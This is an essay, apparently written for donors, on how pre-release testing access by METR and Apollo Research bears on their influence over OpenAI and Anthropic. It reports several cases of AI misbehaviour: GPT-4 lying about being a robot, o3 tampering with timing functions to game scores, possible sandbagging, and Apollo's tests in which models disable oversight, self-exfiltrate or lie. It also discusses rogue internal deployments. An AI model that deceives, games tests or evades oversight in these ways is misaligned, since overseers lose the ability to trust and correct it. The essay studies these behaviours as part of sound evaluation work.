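# What pre-release testing access for METR and Apollo Research shows about their influence on AI companies

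## What access is, and why donors read it as influence

METR and Apollo Research test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model might work against its users. Neither builds such models, but since 2023 the companies that do, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, have sometimes let one or both test a new model before its public release. People in the field call this pre-deployment evaluation, and call an outside tester a third-party evaluator.

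Both organisations started on charitable money, and donors considering giving more have few ways to tell whether the work makes anyone safer. One thing they can see is access, meaning whatever a company gives an evaluator, such as a model, the model's hidden reasoning, internal documents or staff time. Donors can easily mistake this access for proof of influence, which is a change in what a company does that would not have happened without the evaluator.

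### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the centre and took its present name that December; METR's *Updates* page includes both notices. METR studies AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its stated purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. Most of its testing has measured ability, and its best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself runs. More recently METR has also studied whether agents take actions that no human intended, and whether a developer could detect and contain them.

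METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the total at about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, with about $17 million of it for METR. By August 2026 METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. But it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that companies normally bill by the token, a fragment of text. METR uses these for its research and engineering as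 well as its evaluations of the companies' models, and gives no dollar figure for their value.

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, some starter funding and an estimated first-year funding gap of $1.4 million. It tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The tests check whether a model will deceive its user, sabotage work, switch off oversight or deliberately underperform. *A Science of Scheming*, a page on Apollo Research's website, has sixteen entries for tests that companies reported between August 2024 and July 2026 in their system cards, the reports they publish with a model about its tests and safeguards. Twelve entries concern OpenAI models, three concern Anthropic models and one concerns a Meta model.

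Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value for its testing, and it refuses any fee that depends on the result. Outside those contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It raised venture capital and set up a team to sell monitoring tools for AI agents, with companies at the frontier of building or using such agents as its first customers. Philanthropy still pays for its governance work and some of its research. A donor to Apollo therefore now helps fund a business that also sells to the industry it tests.

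Critics doubt that either arrangement makes an evaluator independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the links between AI companies, the billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those charities support. He then applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew everything would have materially less trust in the assessment. He argues from structure and appearance, and gives no example of a finding that was softened because of these ties. Evaluators also need the company's consent for the next test, whatever their funding, and this dependency bears more directly on influence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, and the steps of a normal test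 support this.

### An ordinary test, step by step

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is a fair example of how these tests now run.

Access begins with an agreement between the company and the evaluator. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement to assess how far Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Three months earlier, it worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). Under METR's confidentiality rules, which it explained in a post (METR, 2026), staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation may see its outputs. The rules even treat confirming that METR lacks access to something as a slip, because this reveals information by elimination. These rules are sensible, but donors cannot tell from METR's silence alone whether a company has given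 it access to a model, refused, or never been asked.

Next the company supplies a version of the model. This is often a checkpoint, or snapshot, saved at one point in training, and it may differ from the version the public gets. Apollo describes its snapshot of Claude Opus 4 as "early" and its snapshot of GPT-5.4 as "near-final". Training after the snapshot can remove a fault that the evaluator found or add one that it never saw. In its November 2026 summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published observations from 23 September, almost seven weeks earlier, on a snapshot it elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early".

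The company may also share other material. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received access to the model with its reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers, and companies often hide it from ordinary users. METR based its assessment mainly on the information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models, and used its own tests as a complement. Much of such an evaluation is therefore an outsider's reading of the company's own numbers, which is useful but weaker than an independent measurement.

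METR had an access window of 10 business days for Opus 5.5, measured from its first use of the model to the end of testing. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a test of the model's judgement of conceptual arguments. Evaluators spend much of their effort in any such window on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A low score after two weeks may mean that the model is weak or that the testers ran out of time to elicit its full ability. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which can change their behaviour. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of this evaluation awareness that Apollo had yet observed.

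The company reads the evaluator's write-up before anyone else does. METR drafted the summary in the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Some agreements also give the company a redaction right, which lets it remove material from the evaluator's public report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

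The last stage is the release. Anthropic told customers near the top of its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, had tested the model. It wrote in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing had produced findings consistent with this. METR called its evaluation preliminary in its own summary, published the same day. It wrote that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not attempt to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's aims match what its developers intend. These statements are compatible, but a customer who read only the launch post would think METR had vouched for more than it did.

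The evaluator does not get a vote on the release at any step in this sequence. The sequence also comes late, because internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, often begins before public release. This is one reason both organisations now argue for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Six METR staff began working this way at Anthropic in October 2026, though Anthropic can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

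### Why donors count access

Someone who pays for malaria nets can count the nets and, with some effort, compare death rates in places that did and did not get them. Donors to AI evaluators cannot make a similar comparison, because no AI catastrophe has happened at any company, whether or not it let evaluators in. Evaluators' effects on company decisions are also hard to see. Companies decide on releases in private, and an evaluator that knows why a company changed its mind may have signed an agreement not to tell.

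So donors look for substitutes, and access is an attractive one because it has a date, the company confirms it in print, and most organisations cannot get it. Donors can also reasonably infer that a company that gives outsiders an unreleased model and staff time presumably wants to know what they find. But the company might equally want a respected name in its system card, and ten business days of model use is probably little to give in return.

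Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave a careful account of testing access in a call for proposals that closed to applicants in April 2025. It cited as progress that pre-deployment testers had already used several benchmarks it had funded. It also warned that outside evaluators get limited time and model access, which leads to rushed and uncertain results, and that nobody can rely on companies to keep granting access as security tightens. The use of its benchmarks is a real output, but Open Philanthropy did not infer from it that any company had behaved differently, which is the inference at issue here.

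The evaluators make it easy to read access as influence. The executive summary of Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) opens with "We worked with OpenAI to test o1 before public deployment." It then describes press coverage, expanded partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft, and ends with a request for money. Apollo described its tests as a way to inform companies' deployment strategy, but it named no decision at any of these companies that a test had changed. Two years later, the timeline on Apollo Research's *About* page still lists the o1 test as a milestone for 2024, and "ran evaluations for all major labs" as one for 2025.

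METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for supporters and covering March to June of that year, leads with "unprecedented access" to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With this access, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR said the depth of access let it state this without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It did not list any changes the four companies made as a result.

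None of this is dishonest. METR says its mission is to publish evidence that helps the public, governments and companies make better decisions, and its donation page leads with the finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. A donor who wants better public evidence about AI can reasonably treat deep access as a direct benefit, but the belief that METR or Apollo changes what the companies do needs a different kind of evidence.

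### Five facts inside one word

Much of the confusion comes from using "influence" for any of five separate facts:

1. The company shares a model with the evaluator.
2. The evaluator finds something.
3. The public learns of it.
4. The company changes a test, a safeguard or a document.
5. The company changes whether or when it releases the model.

The items on the list don't always occur together. In 2025, METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, and published its findings without needing anyone's permission. METR later explained that the non-disclosure agreements for its 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. Apollo had a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 but declined to give a formal assessment of it.

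Sharing a model is influence only in a weak sense. The company couldn't have shared it if no evaluator existed, but it may have done nothing else differently. A finding is evidence that the evaluator is competent, but not in itself that it has influence. Publication can matter a great deal, but often through its effect on other people. The head of Apollo and the president of METR both testified to the US Senate in September 2026, and if that led to a law, the evaluators would have influenced the companies through Congress.

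Most donors think of influence as a changed safeguard or a delayed release, but it is hard to show that an evaluator caused either. Companies revise tests and move launch dates for many reasons, and a company may already have planned a fix before an evaluator complained. The best evidence is a statement by the company that it acted because of the evaluator. The next best is a before-and-after record in which the change matches a specific recommendation. An evaluator's own claim that the company listened is weaker evidence, because the evaluator seldom sees the company's deliberations and has an interest in appearing influential.

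The questions are which of these five things happened in each case, from GPT-4 in early 2023 to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and who says so.

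## METR after GPT-4, and the access outsiders wrongly assumed

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it credited ARC Evals, METR's name at the time, with testing early versions of the model. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and worked with more than 50 of them on topics from bias to biological weapons. ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could earn money, rent computers and run copies of itself without human help, which researchers call autonomous replication. ARC Evals worried about this because nobody could easily put a limit on the damage from a model that no longer depended on the people who started it.

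### What ARC Evals tested in 2023

A language model only produces text, so ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a short program that ran whatever code the model wrote and showed it the result. The model could also reason in writing and hand subtasks to copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the testers then gave the model tasks that a self-sustaining AI might need to do, including sending a phishing email to a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

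The testers did much of the work by hand. Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that they had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person carried out its browsing commands. They also could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. Instead they compensated for the faults they thought fine-tuning would remove, for example by asking the model for several next steps and picking the best, or by correcting a fact it had invented. If GPT-4 failed even with this help, it would probably fail without it.

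ARC Evals found the early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of it. But OpenAI also said that ARC Evals never had the final version, which was better at handling longer texts and solving problems, two areas where weakness had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that ARC Evals would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model being launched. OpenAI launched it anyway, so a reliable outside judgement was not a condition of release. OpenAI gave no dates for ARC Evals' work, so the length of its access is unknown.

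One episode from these tests drew far more attention than ARC Evals expected. In OpenAI's short version, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. METR's fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, is less dramatic. The prompt had told the model to hire a human, and a researcher was working the browser. When the model met a CAPTCHA at a login page, it planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, and the researcher replaced that step with the idea of asking the worker. The model came up with the lie itself, but it never logged in because the CAPTCHA timed out. METR said it allowed such hints at the time to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. People who knew only OpenAI's version, which ends when the worker supplies the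 answer, could not have known about the prompt, the researcher's role or the failed login.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used a stricter method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. People stepped in to keep the tests safe, fix broken tools and override the model's refusals, but gave no hints. The team built three agents from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the phishing task, one GPT-4 agent researched someone with the same name as the volunteer target and based its email on that person. The team judged all four agents far from capable of autonomous replication, but warned that its tests could not rule out that ability in the next generation of models, and that fine-tuning might make even the existing models much more competent.

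Two of these agents ran on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was already offering to customers. ARC Evals therefore tested the released model, as OpenAI had said it should, but only after its release and still without the fine-tuning.

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes the Claude test from the company's side. Anthropic had expected the work to be straightforward, but had to divert full-time help from its own evaluations. ARC Evals kept the details of its method to itself, as auditors usually do, and Anthropic realised only when it saw the final report that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour. This is a serious objection to outside testing, because most of the people who know how to get the best performance out of a model work for the company that built it. But some of the difficulty was probably bad luck. A participant later recalled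 that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact.

Both companies shared models with ARC Evals, and part of what it found became public. Neither company mentioned changing anything because of the tests when it described them, and there is no sign that the tests changed a safeguard or a release date.

### What outsiders assumed

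Outsiders understandably but wrongly assumed there was a standing arrangement. ARC Evals wrote on its homepage that it was currently partnering with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their systems. Further down the page, where people skimming could miss it, ARC Evals wrote that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. Anthropic also called the Claude test an audit.

In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had continuing relationships that gave it models before release. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, he wrote, but METR "seems to have had no special access since then." (Kinniment and colleagues named the Claude model they tested as v1.3, so it is uncertain which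 Claude model was tested.) He listed "nothing" for both OpenAI and Anthropic under current outside evaluation before release. The only recent case he found was Google DeepMind, which had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including Britain's AI Safety Institute, but had not let them fine-tune the models.

Stein-Perlman also distinguished evaluation from red-teaming. In red-teaming, individual experts probe a model for perhaps ten hours each, while an evaluation team brings tests it may have spent 10,000 hours developing. A company could therefore truthfully report a lot of red-teaming without giving evaluators any access.

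He was working from public information and could have missed a confidential test, since evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. But by the end of May, METR had posted a clarification that largely supported his finding. It asked people not to think of METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and called the 2023 work informal pilots or research collaborations, with no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. METR also wrote that it had not had the access a proper evaluation needs, and quoted OpenAI's list of what ARC had lacked. Stein-Perlman's finding therefore holds for tests before release, though METR said companies had given it some kinds of non-public access, along with free computing credits, for research.

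Barnes said the same two months later in episode 34 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, and added that she did not understand why there had been so much confusion. She said METR might one day join an official programme with power over releases, but had not done so yet.

Later that year, a METR staff member explained that METR had also spoken up because some people believed it oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public if it saw anything alarming. METR did not want its name to make the companies look safer than they were. Given its non-disclosure agreements, the public could not count on METR to warn them about GPT-4 or Claude, so its silence was no reason to feel reassured.

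### Scarce auditors or reluctant companies

Anthropic's defenders explained the missing tests differently. In an October 2024 online argument about the company's revised safety policy, an Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no outside organisation that could carry out a strong audit, and cited METR's clarification as evidence. On this view, no strong outside audit was yet available for Anthropic to refuse, and the company was paying to help new evaluators get started.

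Critics replied that this reversed the meaning of METR's post. METR had said it was keen to try but lacked the access and the right to publish, both of which Anthropic could provide.

The METR staff member who joined the argument accepted part of the company's case. METR could not promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice, and understood that this annoyed them. It also did not want to discourage competitors by seeming to have claimed the field. But the staff member thought that companies' reluctance to share models and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. If METR was too busy to run a test for a company with a formal arrangement, it would expect to say publicly that it was at fault for the missing test.

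METR has an interest in this answer, but a shortage of evaluators cannot explain why companies seldom offered the less demanding forms of access METR listed, such as letting an evaluator comment on a draft safety policy or test plan, or go through a checklist of good practice. These take little of an evaluator's time. The capacity argument is stronger for full tests, which need skilled staff on both sides, as Anthropic had found in 2023.

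### "In partnership" does not mean "before release"

The record for 2024 is easy to misread because METR sorts its reports by whether a company cooperated, not when. In the list of evaluations on METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the label "Partnership" covers both GPT-4o (report dated 7 August 2024) and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (report dated 30 October).

OpenAI wrote that it worked with METR and Apollo Research on GPT-4o "following the text output only deployment", a line quoted in a post titled *GPT-4o system card*. The public was already using the text version by then. METR ran a simple agent on 77 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general computer use, and compared its results with those of people working under various time limits. It found GPT-4o somewhat more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and slightly less capable than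 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Apollo Research ran 14 tests of whether the model could reason about itself and others, and judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. These measurements were useful but came too late to affect the text release.

OpenAI also used METR's work in tests it ran itself. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company ran ten trials on machine learning tasks that METR had written, and the model failed all ten. This was a small change in what OpenAI did, and METR did not need access to the model for it to happen.

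The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are easy to confuse because Anthropic gave them the same name. It released the original on 20 June 2024 and the upgrade on 22 October. METR published its report on the original eight days after the upgrade came out, more than four months after the original's release. METR therefore probably did the work after release, though the dates alone can't prove it.

METR did test the upgraded version before release. *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* quotes METR's announcement, which described an "independent pre-deployment assessment" and promised a report soon. METR published that report on 31 January 2025, three months after the model's release. The US AI Safety Institute had also tested the upgrade before release and published its results in November (US AISI, 2024), so customers had neither report when they began using the model.

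Leaving aside o1-preview, which METR tested that September, the upgraded Sonnet is the only one of these 2024 cases in which METR clearly had access before release. It came out about a week after people began arguing over whether Anthropic was using outside testers enough. Those following the argument could not have known that METR was testing a new Claude model or had already finished.

Companies decided on access separately for each new model, under terms that could change, so a single test is weak evidence about the next. A donor who took the GPT-4 test as the start of a continuing relationship would have been wrong for about a year, and one who concluded from Stein-Perlman's post that the companies had shut METR out for good would have been wrong within months. Tests on several successive models, with a start date for each, would be much better evidence that a relationship exists, though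 not that it changes anything.

METR's best claim to influence in these years came from policy work, not testing. Barnes told AXRP that she and two colleagues had been working since late 2022 on what AI companies ought to commit to. This led to the responsible scaling policy, in which a company says in advance what test results would make it stop building larger models until it has better safeguards. She said the idea of building the policy around such red lines came mostly from her team. Anthropic published the first one, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents, and more companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Barnes allowed for some independent development at Anthropic, and her account deserves some discount because she is describing her own organization's importance. Still, policy work took only about a tenth of METR's effort and may have done more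 than the GPT-4 and Claude tests to change what companies put in writing.

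## METR on o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, with days or weeks to test

By September 2024, METR was again testing OpenAI's models before release. Over the next seven months it published results on OpenAI's o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR now had fairly regular access, which outsiders had wrongly assumed it already had a year earlier. But it usually had only days or weeks with each model, and it repeatedly warned that such tests could not show that a model was safe.

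### The length of each test

METR received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and the more capable o1-preview on 3 September. Both were reasoning models, which OpenAI trains to produce a long chain of thought. METR stopped testing on 9 September, after 12 days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview. OpenAI released both models three days later. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes these dates from METR's report.

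OpenAI released o1 itself that December. METR had tested an earlier checkpoint and reported its results on 31 January 2025. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, also jointly tested a pre-release version of o1. They called their findings preliminary and said they were not judging whether OpenAI should release the model.

The next two tests were very short. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days and "ran quick experiments" on it. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, according to a line from its report quoted by miclchen. Anthropic released that model in February 2025 and METR published on 4 April, so the week may have been before or after the release.

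OpenAI and METR gave different figures for how long METR spent testing o3 and o4-mini. In the system card of 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that METR's work had spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks". These could both be right if OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* contrasted this hurried test with METR's earlier work on o1, so METR's time with OpenAI's models did not increase with every release.

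OpenAI's system cards confirm the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3, but those for o1-preview and Claude 3.7 rest on miclchen's quotations. miclchen did the research with an AI model, spot-checked the results and advised readers to consult the originals. If all the figures are correct, every known testing window in this period was shorter than the 20 business days that a European code of practice later called appropriate for most such tests.

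### What METR could have done with more time

Some people who read about the o1-preview test asked why METR should need more than ten days, since it already had its tasks and, they assumed, only had to run the new model on them.

The difficulty is the agent scaffold, the kind of program ARC Evals had used to let GPT-4 run code. A scaffold tuned for one model can cause another to fail. For instance, an agent might find the right solution but fail because it called a tool in the wrong format. METR calls these failures spurious because they reflect the set-up more than the model. Testers have to notice them, change the scaffold and rerun the tasks, and each round takes time.

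METR found that o1-mini and o1-preview did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated on its tests of general autonomy and AI research, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". METR was impressed by the models' reasoning and planning, and a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

It is hard to say exactly how many of o1's failures were spurious. In a discussion of METR's o1 results that winter, one commentator used a figure of 70%. A METR researcher replied that METR defined "spurious" broadly and did not expect to fix all such failures easily. The researcher said that with earlier models, a small amount of effort could fix about half of them.

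If an agent failed 60 of 100 tasks, 42 of the failures would be spurious at those rates, and testers could quickly fix about 21 of them, raising the score from 40 to as much as 61. The real gain would probably be smaller, since an agent that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next, and the researcher's estimate of half was rough and based on other models. But even half that gain could change whether a new model looked weaker or stronger than its rivals.

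These errors all lower the score. A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different scaffold or prompts, and nobody can try every alternative. So a score from a short test is a lower bound on ability, while an evaluator who wants to reassure the public needs an upper bound.

After release, customers far outnumber evaluators and spend months finding ways to get more out of a model. The METR researcher noted that agent scaffolds such as AIDE, a program for machine learning work, had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release. The researcher had not seen groundbreaking gains from better scaffolds, but expected o1 to improve by a comparable amount. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-4.5 system card that more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolds might bring out behaviour that neither it nor its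 outside partners had observed.

Companies could make up for a short testing window by giving evaluators an advantage over ordinary users, so that a failure to find dangerous capabilities would be stronger evidence. They could allow fine-tuning, which ARC Evals had lacked with GPT-4, or supply a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The METR researcher said that OpenAI had given experts a version without refusals in some of its own biological tests, but that outside evaluators seldom got such advantages, for practical and economic reasons.

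METR's limited staff time evidently also contributes to thin testing. When METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen in mid-2025, it worked without the developers and so had no company launch date to meet. It still spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones, and warned that other scaffolds might do much better. A longer testing window would help only if METR had staff free to use it, and that need for staff is a better reason for donors to fund METR than access alone.

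### What the short tests found

METR's results from early 2025 are mostly time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method and estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes. METR's estimate for GPT-4.5 was around 30 minutes, which OpenAI published in the model's system card about three weeks before METR published the paper.

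METR ran GPT-4.5 in a scaffold it had optimised for o1, which may have lowered the model's performance. But OpenAI had shared some of its own test results, which put GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, and METR's experiments seemed consistent with them. This made a hurried measurement more believable, though the extra confidence depended partly on OpenAI's own figures. METR thought verifying developers' internal results was a promising direction for outside evaluation, and it may well be a better use of seven days than trying to repeat all the developer's tests.

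A lower bound can also be good enough when a model is far from dangerous. If better elicitation had doubled GPT-4.5's time horizon, the model would still have managed only tasks of about an hour, far short of surviving on its own on rented computers. This argument weakens as models improve, because an error that did not matter at a 30-minute time horizon may matter a lot at a longer one.

METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini and 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, higher than for any other public model and above its own projections from past trends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, retested on the same updated tasks, reached 54 minutes. In the discussion under *METR’s preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one reader asked whether o3 had done better only because METR let it use 16 million tokens on a task and Claude 2 million. A METR staff member answered that METR had originally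 chosen 2 million as high enough not to hold a model back, and that he mostly did not expect a higher limit to help. He added that the 2 million limit might be out of date and that a colleague was checking it, so METR was still reviewing the limit after it had published the results.

The most worrying finding about o3 was that METR caught it reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, in roughly 1% of all attempts. On one task, which was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly fast run. METR counted every successful hack as a failure when it calculated the time horizon.

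METR needed only 15 days to find this, because one clear example is enough to show that a model sometimes cheats. Short tests are much better at finding bad behaviour than at ruling it out. The cheating gave METR another reason to distrust low scores, since a model that manipulates tests might also sandbag, meaning hide its full ability to serve some goal. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in what o3 wrote, but said it would not necessarily be visible there. Evaluators would probably need to study the model's internal reasoning to detect it reliably. OpenAI gave METR deeper access for GPT-5 that summer.

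METR concluded that these results did not indicate significant catastrophic risks from o3. Its report was more guarded about the scores than OpenAI's summary. METR wrote, in lines TechCrunch quoted, that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds and expected higher performance with more elicitation. OpenAI mentioned the 15-day testing period and, in general terms, "known elicitation gaps", but left out METR's expectation that o3 would score higher. METR published its full report the same day, so readers who followed the link could find the missing warning.

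METR's results for o3 also came from earlier checkpoints, although OpenAI said it gave its outside assessors the final launch candidates as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure* reported that a former technical employee of OpenAI called testing checkpoints bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI may be right about the similarity, but outsiders who see only the checkpoint can't verify it.

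### METR's doubts about testing before release

More time would not have met METR's main objection, which was that companies and evaluators were wrong to concentrate on testing just before release. METR made this argument on 17 January 2025, between testing o1 and testing GPT-4.5, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A test in the last weeks before release comes too late to prevent any of this.

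METR therefore wanted companies to test models earlier, at the latest before staff began using them widely. It also asked for stronger security, better monitoring of internal use, and rules for companies on disclosing dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers. It said extra effort would be better directed at these measures than at further testing before release. METR criticised a focus on "closed-door pre-deployment testing by a few select organizations", of which it was one, but still thought such tests were probably necessary and did not want companies to stop them.

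METR's doubts about its own tests are fairly credible, because an evaluator that raises money partly on the strength of its access has a reason to make its tests sound conclusive. Those doubts also support METR's case for deeper access, which it wanted anyway. But the argument about timing does not depend on METR's motives.

OpenAI let METR make part of this criticism in OpenAI's system cards. The cards for GPT-4.5 and o3, published almost seven weeks apart, contain the same two sentences from METR. In them, METR warns that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model, and that firmer assurances might require tests during development. OpenAI ran its own automated tests throughout GPT-4.5's training, while METR got an earlier checkpoint for a week. In its April report on o3, METR said again that testing abilities before release was "not a sufficient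 risk management strategy by itself".

### Whether any release changed

No public record shows that any of these tests changed a release or its date. OpenAI released o1-preview three days after METR stopped work, which left little time for changes. For GPT-4.5 and o3, OpenAI said the decisive risk ratings came from its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the company's own tests for catastrophic risk. The group rated GPT-4.5 medium risk overall and low risk for autonomy, and it decided that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the "High" level in any category. OpenAI did not say that METR's results influenced either decision.

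This is only weak evidence that METR lacked influence, because METR gave OpenAI little reason to delay a launch. It found o1-preview no more capable than the best public model and GPT-4.5 weaker than o1, and it did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. Even a company willing to postpone a launch on METR's advice would have gone ahead.

The cheating by o3 is a better test of METR's influence, since it was an unwelcome finding that OpenAI could have acted on. OpenAI published the finding, with the 5 in 24 figure and a description of the trick, which helps anyone who relies on the model's work. But OpenAI mentioned no change to the model in its summary of the finding, and it launched o3 on the day METR's report came out.

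OpenAI shared some of its internal results for both GPT-4.5 and o3, and METR said that this made its GPT-4.5 findings more robust. OpenAI also gave METR about twice as long to test o3 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not said that METR's complaints were the reason, and it is just as likely that OpenAI allowed more time because o3 was more capable.

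## Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3, Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an outside evaluator's advice against deployment in the earlier cases. Fortune (2025) reported the advice within two days and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing model cards.

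Apollo advised against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and the version Anthropic released schemed less. This doesn't prove that Apollo's advice caused the improvement, because Anthropic may have been fixing the snapshot's worst fault before Apollo objected.

### What Apollo tested

Opus 4 was the first model on which Anthropic conducted a broad alignment assessment. To reduce the risk of blind spots in that work, Anthropic contracted with Apollo to examine whether an early snapshot was able to commit sabotage and whether it was inclined to.

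Apollo largely reused the methods from its December 2024 research on in-context scheming, which is scheming for a goal that the model picks up during the test. In a typical test, the model works as an agent for an invented company. The testers give it a goal, let it discover a threat to that goal, such as a plan to replace the model, and leave it a chance to act covertly. They then check whether it copies itself to another server or disables oversight, and whether it lies when they question it.

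Apollo ran these tests in different settings, because a model that schemes only under pressure is less worrying than one that schemes without it. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes the settings. With a strong nudge, the prompt told the model to pursue its goal and added that "nothing else matters". With no nudge, the prompt only stated the goal. One task, which tested whether the model would deliberately underperform to avoid having an ability removed, also had a version with no goal.

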